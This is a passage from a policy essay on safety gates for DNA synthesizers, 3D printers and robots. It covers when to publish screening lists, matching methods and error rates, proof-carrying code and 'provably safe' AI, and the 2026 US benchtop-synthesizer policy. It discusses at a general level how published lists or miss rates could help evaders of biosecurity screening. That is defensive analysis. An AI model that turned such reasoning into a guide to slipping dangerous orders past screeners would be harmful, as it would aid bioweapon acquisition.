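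## Deciding what to publish about the criteria

People who want a gate's criteria kept secret and people who want them published often mean different things by "criteria". A gate has a list of forbidden items, a method for comparing commands with that list, and error rates that testers measure. It may also use *keys*, which are secret numbers that software uses to scramble data or sign approvals. A standard can treat each of these separately, since publishing one need not reveal the others.

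Existing systems differ considerably in how much about their criteria is public. SecureDNA is a free service that checks DNA orders against a database of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it keeps both the orders and the hazards private. The table compares SecureDNA with the banknote detector and with section 837-aa, the part of New York's printer law that covers the gun-file library.

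| | Banknote detector | New York's section 837-aa | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden items | Anyone can look at a banknote, but the central banks don't describe what the detector looks for | Only approved developers and experts may see the library | The database holds scrambled entries, and some could be secret |
| Matching method | Secret | Left to developers and future rules | Public code, except the part that builds the database |
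| Error rates | Unpublished | The state must publish performance standards, but need not publish each product's results | Published false-alarm results |
| Keys | None disclosed | Not mentioned | Several servers each hold a share |

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Cipher machines pass through many hands, and sooner or later an enemy will get hold of one and take it apart. Replacing every machine is slow and expensive, but changing a key is quick. A designer should therefore keep the secret small and easy to replace.

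A gate that checks signed approvals fits this advice. The approving office signs each approval with a private key, and each device checks the signature with the matching public key. The office can publish everything except the private key, including its criteria for approving jobs.

A recognizer often has no key. The closest thing is its list, which is hard to keep secret because it is large and many developers need copies. A leak is also permanent, because a toxin gene is just as dangerous after somebody publishes it, whereas a central bank can change the mark on its notes.

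Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy knows the system. They can do that while keeping the system private, so the principle doesn't require publishing everything, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to. Applying it to a recognizer would mean measuring the miss rate against two groups of evaders, one with full documentation and one without. If the two rates are close, secrecy adds little and the developer might as well publish the documentation. If they are far apart, the gate depends on a secret that someone will probably learn, and a standard should treat the higher miss rate as the long-run one.

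Secrecy can still be useful for a while, particularly against casual users who would never study a detector. The central banks' confidentiality agreements over the banknote software suggest that the banks relied on this. But the software is in ordinary products, so anyone who wants to study it can buy a copy.

### The list can be dangerous in itself

Baum and colleagues argue that criminals might misuse a DNA list of biological threats, whereas the anti-counterfeiting specification for banknotes in an office printer gives them nothing to misuse. The DNA list also needs regular updates, and each update could draw attention to something few people knew was dangerous.

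The more detailed a list is, the more it can help an attacker. Governments publish the names of the pathogens and toxins they control, which reveals very little to an attacker. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that official lists are not organized by sequence, so someone has to work out which stretches of DNA matter. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium did part of this work, and in 2025 it created a separate group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to develop a shared list with outside experts. A detailed list of that kind, with notes on what makes each sequence harmful, could save an attacker a good deal of research.

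Much of the content on lists of prohibited items is already public. SecureDNA's design allows secret entries, but when Baum and colleagues described it, every hazard in the database was publicly known. Popular gun files are also public, though New York's scans of seized firearms may include designs that were never online. A standard could therefore apply ordinary access rules to items that anyone can find and strict ones to the rest.

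A published list can also help evaders by showing what it omits. This is true even if the keepers publish only entries that are already public, because readers could still see which well-known items are missing. Honest researchers could use the same information to report omissions, and whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how quickly the keepers can fix them.

### Comparing an order with a list that neither side reveals

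Screening normally requires one side to trust the other. Either the DNA company sends its customers' orders, which may contain trade secrets, to whoever holds the list, or the holder sends the list to the company. Cryptographic methods can compare the orders with the list without either side revealing its data.

SecureDNA cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each piece into a value, using a key split among several servers. The company disguises each piece before sending it to the servers, so they never see the order. The database contains hazards scrambled with the same key, so a piece that matches a hazard produces a value that is also in the database.

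A toy example shows how a server can help scramble a number that it can't see. Each step of the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. A public formula turns one piece of the order into the number 3.
2. The company picks a random number, 4, and calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. It sends the 12 to two key servers.
3. The first server's share of the key is 2, and it returns 12² = 144, which leaves 6. The second server's share is 5, and it returns 12⁵, which leaves 18.
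4. The company multiplies the answers. 6 × 18 = 108, which leaves 16.
5. The company removes its own disguise. In this small system, cubing a number undoes the fourth power, and 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 2.

The result is the same as 3⁷, the original number scrambled with the combined key of 2 + 5 = 7. The servers received only the 12, and the company never learned the 7. If the database contains a 2, the order includes a listed hazard. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can work backwards by trying every possibility. SecureDNA's method of sharing the key is also more elaborate.

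Splitting the key also protects the list. Someone with both the database and the whole key could scramble one guess after another and see which were listed. If the key is split, someone who stole the database would also need several servers to scramble each guess.

Scrambling destroys any resemblance between similar sequences, so this method can find only exact matches, and its database has to include many variants of each hazard. This makes it a poor fit for printers, which need to recognize shapes that are close to a listed gun part. Other cryptographic methods can measure similarity on hidden data, but they require much more computing. A printer without an internet connection also couldn't consult the servers.

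Cryptography also can't hide the verdict, so any customer who receives a refusal learns something about the list. The usual remedies are to check who customers are and limit how many queries they can make. Private matching makes oversight harder in one respect, because the companies that enforce the list can't read it and have to trust that its keepers have included the right things and nothing else.

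### Publishing the method and its weaknesses

The case for publishing the matching method is stronger than the case for publishing the list. Outsiders who can read a method find mistakes that its designers missed. For example, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues found weaknesses in SecureDNA in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, and a later version included a fix. The SecureDNA team withholds the code that generates its database, presumably because that code would reveal how the team chooses the entries. It seems sensible to publish the method and withhold that kind of code.

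Publishing a newly discovered weakness before developers have a patch would help evaders immediately, so it needs different treatment from a finished method. When the group behind the 2025 DNA study faced this problem, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN asked, "Who can we safely tell?", according to Microsoft. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included.

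Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, lists a technical report on the problem dated 27 October 2023, but *Science* did not publish the study until October 2025. The most sensitive data are still available only through controlled access, so researchers must request them and a gatekeeper decides whether to grant the request. Microsoft reports that *Science* has recognized the arrangement as a model for publishing sensitive research.

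The group's test for whom to include is reasonable on security grounds, since telling people who pass it adds little risk. But the test favours insiders. A critic without protein-design tools, or a small laboratory in another country, would fail it and have to take the results on trust. Controlled access partly corrects this if the gatekeeper admits sceptics as well as collaborators.

New York's rules for its gun-file library raise the same problem. The New York State Senate's text opens the library to printer manufacturers, vendors with demonstrated software expertise, and experts in computational design or public safety, so that they can develop or improve blocking technology. Someone who wants to check whether the state has added files that don't belong there has no clear right to see the library. An expert admitted for another reason who notices such a file is not allowed to publish it,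 and it is unclear how much the expert could say about the file.

The library can leak from any manufacturer that receives a copy. The state could reduce this risk by keeping the files on its own computers and running developers' software there. Developers would receive only their scores and general information about errors. This would slow their work, especially if they train AI models on the library, so the state might use this arrangement only for the designs that are hardest to find elsewhere.

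### Error rates and strategic ambiguity

A recognizer's false-alarm rate is the easiest fact about it to make public. Buyers who learn that a printer wrongly refuses one toy in 500 can choose a more accurate printer, and the figure is of almost no use to someone trying to evade the recognizer.

Miss rates are more sensitive because they could direct an offender to the weakest product. IFP's guide to securing the DNA supply chain therefore argues for *strategic ambiguity*, meaning that offenders should not be able to tell which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. The guide compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for recovering stolen cars that American cities began adopting in the 1980s. Car theft fell sharply in those cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had the device, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

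The comparison with car trackers probably overstates how much ambiguity helps with DNA. A professional thief steals many cars, so a small risk per theft adds up. If 2 percent of cars have a tracker, the chance of taking at least one in 50 thefts is about 64 percent. Someone who wants dangerous DNA may need only a few successful orders. IFP's own modelling supports this caution. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent made little difference, the benefits grew quickly after 50 to 60 percent, and the guide sets a goal of more than 80 percent. Ambiguity can't make up for suppliers that don't screen well, though it helps when most of them do.

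The guide also warns against public lists of suppliers that screen, because they show offenders which suppliers to avoid. Writing for Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the guide, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that ambiguity was one of their four goals for 2030. In the same November post, they welcomed the new US screening policy as a big step towards those goals.

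CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that, under that policy, the US health department will maintain a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", the companies from which federally funded researchers must buy. Researchers need to know who is on the list to follow the rule. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not bind suppliers that sell only to private customers. A supplier's absence from the list may therefore be a hint that it doesn't screen, although some unlisted suppliers will screen voluntarily.

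The list of compliant suppliers would reveal much less if every supplier had to meet the standard, as NTI wants Congress to require, because an offender would learn only that lawful suppliers screen. Publishing the names is most harmful when a rule covers only part of the market, which is also when honest buyers most need them. The regulator should probably publish them in that case, because the rule can't protect anyone if buyers are unable to follow it. It can still withhold each supplier's miss rate.

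NIST's monthly exercise already takes this approach by publishing typical scores without company names. But customers can't put pressure on a poor performer they can't identify. A regulator that knew the names could instead give the company a deadline to improve. It could also publish how many companies fell below the minimum and how long they took to recover.

When test results are secret, outsiders can't verify claims based on them. A 2025 study suggested that many DNA suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but experts disagreed about its methods. IFP's guide responds that several non-public studies confirmed the general finding. This may well be true, and the studies involved industry and government, but a supplier or legislator who doubts it cannot check.

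### Why a safety rule can usually be public

Suppose a robot's gate blocks any movement faster than 250 millimetres a second. Knowing this limit doesn't help anyone exceed it, because the gate calculates the speed of each movement. The manufacturer can therefore print the limit in the manual, which will help programmers make fewer mistakes.

A gun-part recognizer is different because it measures only resemblance, so someone who knows what it measures has some idea which harmful parts it would miss. The danger of publishing criteria therefore depends on the gap between what the gate checks and the harm its designers want to prevent. A speed limit has no gap if its purpose is to prevent fast movements, but it has some gap if its purpose is to prevent injuries, since a slow arm can still crush a hand. Even then, publication mostly helps, because the people who work beside the robot can see what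 the rule leaves out and ask for another one.

### How users can contest a secret criterion

A person whose printer refuses a job under secret criteria may not know whether the cause is a mistake, a broad definition or a fault in the machine. Section 837-aa gives owners no procedure for finding out. It also doesn't require the state to tell the public how many files the library contains or what kinds of objects they show, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the library had expanded beyond guns, an expansion the EFF fears.

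It would help if the printer had to give a reason for each refusal, such as the category that the job matched (a machine-gun conversion part, for example), without showing the file behind the match. The owner of a shelf bracket could then dispute the refusal, and a reviewer with access to the library could compare the bracket with the file it matched and reply within a fixed time. In the earlier illustration, a recognizer wrongly refused 9,999 of a million jobs. If one owner in ten appealed and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 250 hours. The developer should also correct the recognizer after a successful appeal so that other owners don't have the same bracket refused.

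Some refusals are correct but still stop lawful work. SecureDNA handles these with exemption tokens, digital certificates that let an authorized laboratory order a listed hazard after a refusal. A token doesn't help a customer whose harmless sequence is refused because it resembles a hazard, so a standard also needs a way to correct mistaken refusals.

Independent inspectors could monitor the list on everyone's behalf by checking a random sample of entries against the legal definition each year and reporting how many did not belong. In the meantime, the list's keepers could publish the number of entries in each category and the number they had added or removed. According to NTI, under the new US policy NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, so a single agency could publish these figures for every screener it verifies.

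The keepers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list each month. This is a short number that software calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. The fingerprint would not reveal the entries, but a court or inspector examining a disputed refusal could use it to check whether the keepers had altered that month's list before handing it over.

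## Writing a safety rule and checking a proof against it

Computer scientists showed in the 1990s that a host can check a proof that a program is safe before running the program. Such proofs are less reliable for physical devices because the world model they depend on may be wrong.

### Proof-carrying code

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. Some applications run much faster if part of their code runs inside the kernel, but faulty code there can damage everything else on the computer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described how a kernel can safely accept such code from an untrusted source. Their method, which they called *proof-carrying code*, has four steps.

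1. The host, which is the system that will run the program, publishes a safety rule. The rule lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each, such as which parts of memory it may read.
2. The producer writes a program, finds a proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both to the host.
3. The host works out from the program exactly what needs proving. Its checker then verifies that the enclosed proof establishes that statement.
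4. If the proof is valid, the host runs the program, as many times as it likes.

In the third step, the host computes the statement to be proved itself, so a producer can't substitute a valid proof of something else. Necula calls this statement the *verification condition*. The host derives it by going backwards through the program and recording what must be true before each instruction for the rest to be safe.

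Suppose a tool starts somewhere between 0 and 100 millimetres along a rail, and a program moves it forward 20 millimetres and then another 30. The safety rule is that the tool must never pass the 160-millimetre mark. Working backwards, the tool must be at 130 or less before the second move, and therefore at 110 or less before the first. The verification condition is the arithmetic statement that every starting position from 0 to 100 is at most 110. This is true, so the program is safe from every permitted starting position.

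Deriving the verification condition from the program also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program on its way to the host, the condition normally changes and the old proof no longer matches it. Occasionally an altered program and proof will still pass, but then the altered program also obeys the rule. Necula concludes that any alteration is either detected or harmless, even without a digital signature. "Harmless" means only that the program still obeys the rule. An altered print job could stay within a speed limit and still produce the wrong shape.

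Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select the network messages an application needs. The host checked each filter's proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter then ran at full speed because the host didn't need to monitor it. These filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones for a widely used system that interprets each filter and checks its memory use as it runs.

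### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is cheap

Each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A checker confirms each step in order, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Finding a proof requires choosing each step, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every choice. If there were ten options at every step, a 20-step proof would be one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, but the checker would have only 20 steps to confirm.

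In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of MetaMath, a mathematical proof system whose checker is only 300 lines long and can check proofs from across mathematics. They also explain that breaking a problem up makes a proof easier to find. If a 20-step proof with ten options at each step splits into two separate halves of ten steps, the search covers 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences instead of 10²⁰.

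Loops cause much of the difficulty in proofs about programs. Imagine a program that starts a tool at 100 millimetres a second and then repeatedly raises the speed by 10, but only when the new speed would be 200 or less. It may run for hours, so nobody can check every pass through the loop. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true however many times the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that the speed is never above 200, and the checker has to confirm two things:

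- The invariant is true at the start, because 100 is less than 200.
- If it is true before a pass, it is true afterwards, because the program raises the speed only when the result stays within the limit.

Those two short checks cover any number of passes, but someone must first find the invariant. It is obvious in this program but can be very hard to find in larger ones, and Necula names this as the main reason proofs are hard to produce.

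The producer can make the task easier by changing the program. Necula suggests adding tests that run at well-chosen points, like the one above that compares the new speed with 200. He also proposes compilers that write the proof while they translate the program, since a compiler already has information about why the translated code is safe.

The effort is worthwhile because a proof covers cases that nobody has tested. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy experiment with an AI system that had learned to add numbers from examples. Software extracted the system's method as ordinary program code, and a verification tool then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, which testing even a billion sums could not establish.

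### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want physical machines to work the same way. The secure hardware behind their *provable contracts* might demand a proof, a digital signature or some other cryptographic evidence before it lets a machine act. This is supposed to make the machine physically unable to break the contract, whereas ordinary contracts rely on the threat of court.

They let AI write programs and search for proofs, but not write the checker. People decide what the rule should be, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. Because rules need updating, "provable meta-contracts" control how people may change a contract, for example by requiring a vote first. A device standard needs something similar, because anyone who can rewrite a machine's safety rule controls the machine.

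The proposal would require safety proofs at several points. In its example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. It would require separate proofs from the design software, the computer chips that run it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones, so the plan could fail at any stage.

Much of this doesn't exist yet, as they acknowledge. Their list of open problems includes a practical theory of provably compliant hardware, covering everything from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers. A software host can describe exactly what each instruction does to memory, but the maker of a robot arm has to describe motors, loads and friction, which can be known only approximately.

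### World model, safety rule and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, divides the work into a world model, a safety rule and a *verifier*. The verifier shows that the system obeys the rule, provided the world model is right. Unlike a checker, it also has to produce the proof or, where no proof is available, a limit on the probability of failure.

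Without a world model, a rule can cover only the command itself. For example, a gate can check "No speed in this file exceeds 200" by reading the numbers in the file. Checking "The tool will not hit the barrier" also requires a model of how well the tool brakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the safety rule and the verifier. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. Safety rules range from people's gut judgements, through handwritten rules with a limited scope, to a complete account of what humans want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. A standard-setter could use these scales to set a separate minimum for each part, since an excellent proof does not make up for a poor world model.

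A world model can be useful without predicting everything. Nobody can predict exactly what a person near a robot will do, but the model can assume the person may move in any direction at up to, say, two metres a second. The verifier then has to show that the rule holds for all of those movements. This is safer than guessing the most likely movement, but it makes the robot slow down or stop more often than necessary.

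The authors also give a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the rule will hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, this comes to about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. A print job may have 100,000 moves, so 99 percent confidence in the whole job would require an error rate of about one in ten million per move. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest letting a system run for a limited time before it needs fresh verification.

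People can write the world model for a simple machine by hand, but for a robot in a busy kitchen, AI would probably have to learn much of it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that allow formal analysis, so that the agents can detect and correct departures from a rule. Good predictions are not enough, according to Yu's survey of the field, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026). Errors in what a system observes, remembers or carries out can also lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a robot that predicts its braking perfectly can still hit a wall if its position sensor is wrong by ten millimetres.

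### A worked example: stopping before a barrier

Suppose a tool head moves towards a fixed barrier at speed v and starts to brake when it is 40 millimetres away. The manufacturer guarantees that it slows by at least a = 500 millimetres per second every second. Braking to a stop takes v/a seconds, and the average speed during that time is v/2, so the tool travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The safety rule is therefore

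v²/(2a) ≤ 40

| Speed (mm/s) | Stopping distance if a = 500 | Gate's decision | Stopping distance if a is really 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 32.4 mm | Runs it | 40.5 mm |
| 200 | 40 mm | Runs it, exactly at the limit | 50 mm |
| 220 | 48.4 mm | Refuses it | 60.5 mm |

Most printing is well within this limit. A nozzle moving at 2,400 millimetres a minute (40 millimetres a second), as in the G-code command near the start, would stop within 1.6 millimetres.

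For a single move at a known speed, the gate can do this arithmetic itself and needs no certificate. Proofs become useful when the command is a program in which the tool's speed depends on loops or sensor readings. For example, the proof for the earlier program, which raises the speed in steps of 10, shows that the speed never exceeds 200. The formula then shows that the tool always stops in time.

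Suppose someone has fitted a heavier tool and the real deceleration is only 400. A tool moving at the certified speed of 200 needs 50 millimetres to stop, so it hits the barrier at about 89 millimetres a second. Every step of the proof was valid and the checker worked correctly, but the world model wrongly gave the deceleration as 500. Even the move at 180, which seemed to have plenty of room, overshoots by half a millimetre.

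A world model can also leave something out, such as the brakes' response time. If the brakes take 0.02 seconds to respond, a tool moving at 200 millimetres per second travels 4 millimetres before it begins to slow and needs 44 millimetres in total to stop. Including the delay lowers the speed limit to about 190 millimetres per second. Such an omission is harder to catch than a wrong number because people don't measure a quantity they haven't thought of.

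There are two main ways to protect against such errors. The manufacturer can base the guarantee on the worst conditions it expects, such as the heaviest permitted tool and worn parts. If the guaranteed braking figure is then 400, the speed limit becomes about 179. The machine can also keep checking the model while it works. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and having a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For example, the tool head could measure its braking every morning and lower its speed limit if the result fell below the guarantee. A standard should therefore state who vouches for the figure of 500, under what load, and how often someone must measure it again.

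The rule covers only stopping distance, not what the printer makes, so the gate would run a file for a gun part if all its moves were slow and certified. A state that wanted to block gun parts would still need a recognizer, human approval or a separate rule about shapes.

### Can a proof apply to the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification is unlikely to provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Replying at length in the comments on the post, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. In general, he argues that people should choose narrow, precise rules and design machines from the start so that it is possible to prove the rules hold. This answers some of Dickson's objections well but barely addresses others.

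Dickson begins by noting that proofs are about symbols, while machines are physical. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the code would not cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail. The proof did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

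Omohundro answers that engineers have long relied on models of physical things, and that bridges designed with these models rarely fall down. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. A formal proof could show that a new bridge design follows all the accepted rules, so its buyers would not have to take an expert's word for it.

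Omohundro also points out that a proof does not have to simulate everything that happens. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy, and this alone limits how far it can travel. The stopping-distance formula likewise gives the answer without following the tool from moment to moment.

This seems a good answer for simple machines with well-measured parts. Its weak point, as another commenter noted, is that design rules for bridges assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed all the rules and still fell down. A device that hostile users may operate therefore needs a rule tied very closely to the harm. The stopping-distance rule is tied closely enough to collisions, because a tool that stops in time has not hit the barrier, whatever its operator intended.

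Dickson writes that no engineered system comes with the kind of physical guarantee that advocates describe. The nearest counterexample in the discussion is ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. One commenter notes that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin published a formal verification of it in 2015 and that the US aviation regulator has since deployed it. Another says the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. ACAS X therefore partly supports both sides. It shows that a proof about a narrow rule can be useful in a real and dangerous setting, but also that the guarantee covers only what the world model describes.

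They also differ over guarantees that fall short of certainty. Dickson says that limiting a DNA synthesizer's chance of making a dangerous pathogen to 1 percent would be much less interesting than ruling it out. A commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow limits on probability. The value of such a limit depends on what causes the failures. When failures come from ordinary wear, as with brakes, a collision risk of one in ten million per move is a useful guarantee. But an attacker can keep trying, so even a 1 percent chance per attempt soon adds up.

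### The difficulty of defining harmless DNA

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The system would need a world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", and no such model is close to complete. The paper notes that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

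Dickson argues that such a model is far away, because precisely predicting what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the person's whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

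Dickson's standard is probably too strict. Biologists judge many sequences reasonably well without simulating a person, and the function-predicting screeners described earlier are an attempt to automate that judgment. But both produce predictions that are sometimes wrong, so neither can provide a proof.

A software developer in the same discussion explained why some rules are much harder to prove than others. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that depends only on the program and the machine. To prove that the program will never harm another computer, the programmer would need a description of every computer it might contact, including its undiscovered bugs. The claim that a piece of DNA is harmless is of this second kind, and living bodies are far less well understood than computers.

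Omohundro replies that the machine only needs to prove something much simpler than the harmlessness of DNA, for example that it makes only sequences that a responsible body has approved and signed. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly list synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens among the easier early goals.

That second rule can be made precise, for example as "the machine never produces a 50-letter stretch that appears on this list." A proof could then show that the synthesizer compares every order with the whole list before it makes anything. This would be useful because it would rule out bugs that let an order skip the check. However, the machine would still make any dangerous sequence that the list omits, so it would miss the same sequences as a recognizer using the same list. The narrow rule avoids Dickson's objection because it no longer requires the DNA to be harmless.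 Anyone who advertises a "provably safe" synthesizer on this basis should state exactly what the proof covers.

### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

Suppose a buyer receives a synthesizer with a flawless proof that machines of this design obey the rule. Dickson asks how the buyer can know that the machine matches the design, since it may have a manufacturing defect or someone may have changed it. He concludes that proofs about physical machines will need intensive and continuous inspection to back them up, which removes much of their appeal as evidence that anyone can check.

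Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this. They want hardware that deletes its cryptographic keys when it senses tampering, and they point to the secure chips already in phones and watches as a start. The machine would need those keys to operate, so tampering would stop it from working. Omohundro adds that trustworthy records could show who made each component and how its owners maintained it.

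These measures are sensible but unfinished. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems still includes proving that a machine will detect every physically possible attack and building sensors whose readings a checker can rely on. They also warn that someone could deliberately trigger a self-disabling response to put a machine out of action. A false alarm from the tamper sensor would also disable an innocent owner's machine. A hospital's synthesizer should probably lock itself until an engineer arrives rather than destroy its own parts.

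A narrow rule does little to answer this objection, because a rule about stopping distance depends on intact hardware just as much as a rule about harmless DNA does. But less hardware matters under a narrow rule, so an inspector can concentrate on the checker, the brakes, and the sensors that measure position and speed. A regulator could also buy machines at random, measure how quickly they stop, and confirm that they refuse commands that lack a valid certificate. These tests would give a failure rate for machines as sold, which a proof about the design cannot provide.

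### Safe commands that nobody has proved safe

A gate that requires proofs will refuse some safe commands because its world model is cautious. For example, if a new tool head actually brakes at 600 millimetres per second squared, a move at 215 millimetres per second would stop within 38.5 millimetres. The gate still refuses the move, because the guaranteed braking is only 500 millimetres per second squared and the world model limits speed to 200 millimetres per second.

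Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the lack of a safety proof is a real warning. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the starting assumptions allow. If no proof of safety exists, then some permitted situation is unsafe, and a clever enough adversary may find it.

The theorem is correct, but it supports less than this suggests. The unsafe situation exists in the world model and may never occur in reality. For the move at 215, that situation is a tool head that brakes at only 500, which this one does not. The theorem is also about whether a proof exists, while a gate can only act on whether someone has found one. A chip engineer in the comments on Dickson's post mentioned a 2023 paper in which proving a single division circuit correct took 7.5 hours of computing, even with the problem broken into parts. Another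 commenter replied that a chip designer has to do this only once per design. Someone who prints a different object every evening would need a new proof each time.

Omohundro accepts the refusals because he thinks whoever builds a system should have to show that it is safe, and should not expose the public to it without provable limits on its dangers. He expects the extra work to be manageable. Formal proofs tend to be four to ten times as long as the informal arguments behind them, so an engineer who understands why a design is safe has already done much of the work of proving it. AI is also making proofs easier to find.

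His strict position is easier to defend for a DNA synthesizer than for a hobbyist's printer, where most refusals would waste the owner's evening without preventing any harm. A narrow rule makes the position more practical for printers. Nearly every ordinary print move satisfies the stopping-distance rule by a wide margin, so proofs would be short and refusals rare. If the gate instead required proof that each printed object was harmless, it would refuse almost everything.

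Necula's idea of a compiler that produces proofs applies to slicers too. A slicer already sets the speed of every move and could attach a proof as it writes the G-code, so hobbyists would not have to write proofs themselves. The printer would need to rely only on its own checker, so owners could use any slicer that produced valid proofs, including one they had modified.

A gate can also restrict a job instead of refusing it. Omohundro suggests that when a computation might take too long, designers should give it a time limit and a safe alternative. Similarly, a printer that received a job without a certificate could run it with every move capped at 50 millimetres a second. At that speed the tool stops within 2.5 millimetres if the guarantee is right, and within about 3.1 if the real deceleration is 400. The owner of an unproved but harmless job would then wait longer for the part instead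 of going without it. This works because slowing down removes the danger of a collision. It would not help with a rule about what the printer makes, such as a ban on gun parts, because the printer would still make the prohibited part.

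## Devices that run only approved jobs

A synthesizer that refuses jobs by default needs a certificate other than a proof of safety, because nobody can write "this DNA is harmless" as a safety rule. The certificate can be evidence that a person or a trusted program has approved the job. In November 2026 the United States adopted a requirement of this kind for new benchtop synthesizers, but it binds only laboratories that receive federal research money.

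### The US policy on DNA synthesis

Central companies that screen their customers and orders still make nearly all synthetic DNA, as Carter explains in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*. When a laboratory uses a benchtop synthesizer, nobody from such a company sees the order. The US health department's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its screening guidance also classifies floor-standing synthesizers as benchtop devices if the seller intends researchers to use them themselves or in an institution's shared facility.

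Few US rules applied to these machines until recently. The health department's guidance was voluntary, yet the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* lists it among the most noteworthy government efforts. In 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) issued a framework covering benchtop machines bought for federally funded life sciences research, but suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

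The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution's grant, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI, a supplier must do the following to qualify:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through a screener that NIST has verified
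- verify who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

CITI Program notes that providers, manufacturers and outside vendors may meet these requirements jointly. A small manufacturer could therefore hire a screening service instead of building its own.

NIST will write the standards and test both screeners and suppliers as an adversary would. The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop machines, but the new policy also controls what the machines do after they are sold. Each machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

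The penalties fall mainly on funding recipients. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to route all DNA purchases through one office.

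The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, 王 reports, which puts the last of them around 11 October 2027.

### What an authorization shows

The benchtop rule relies on a chain of trust. NIST tests and verifies a screener. The screener compares a proposed sequence with its list of sequences of concern and authorizes the job if it finds no match. The machine then confirms that the authorization is genuine and runs the job.

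The authorization therefore shows that a recognizer that passed NIST's tests found no match for this sequence, but not that the sequence is harmless or that any person has looked at it. If the screener flagged the sequence and a specialist later cleared it, the authorization records the specialist's judgement instead. A standard should require each authorization to state which of these happened and which version of the list the screener used.

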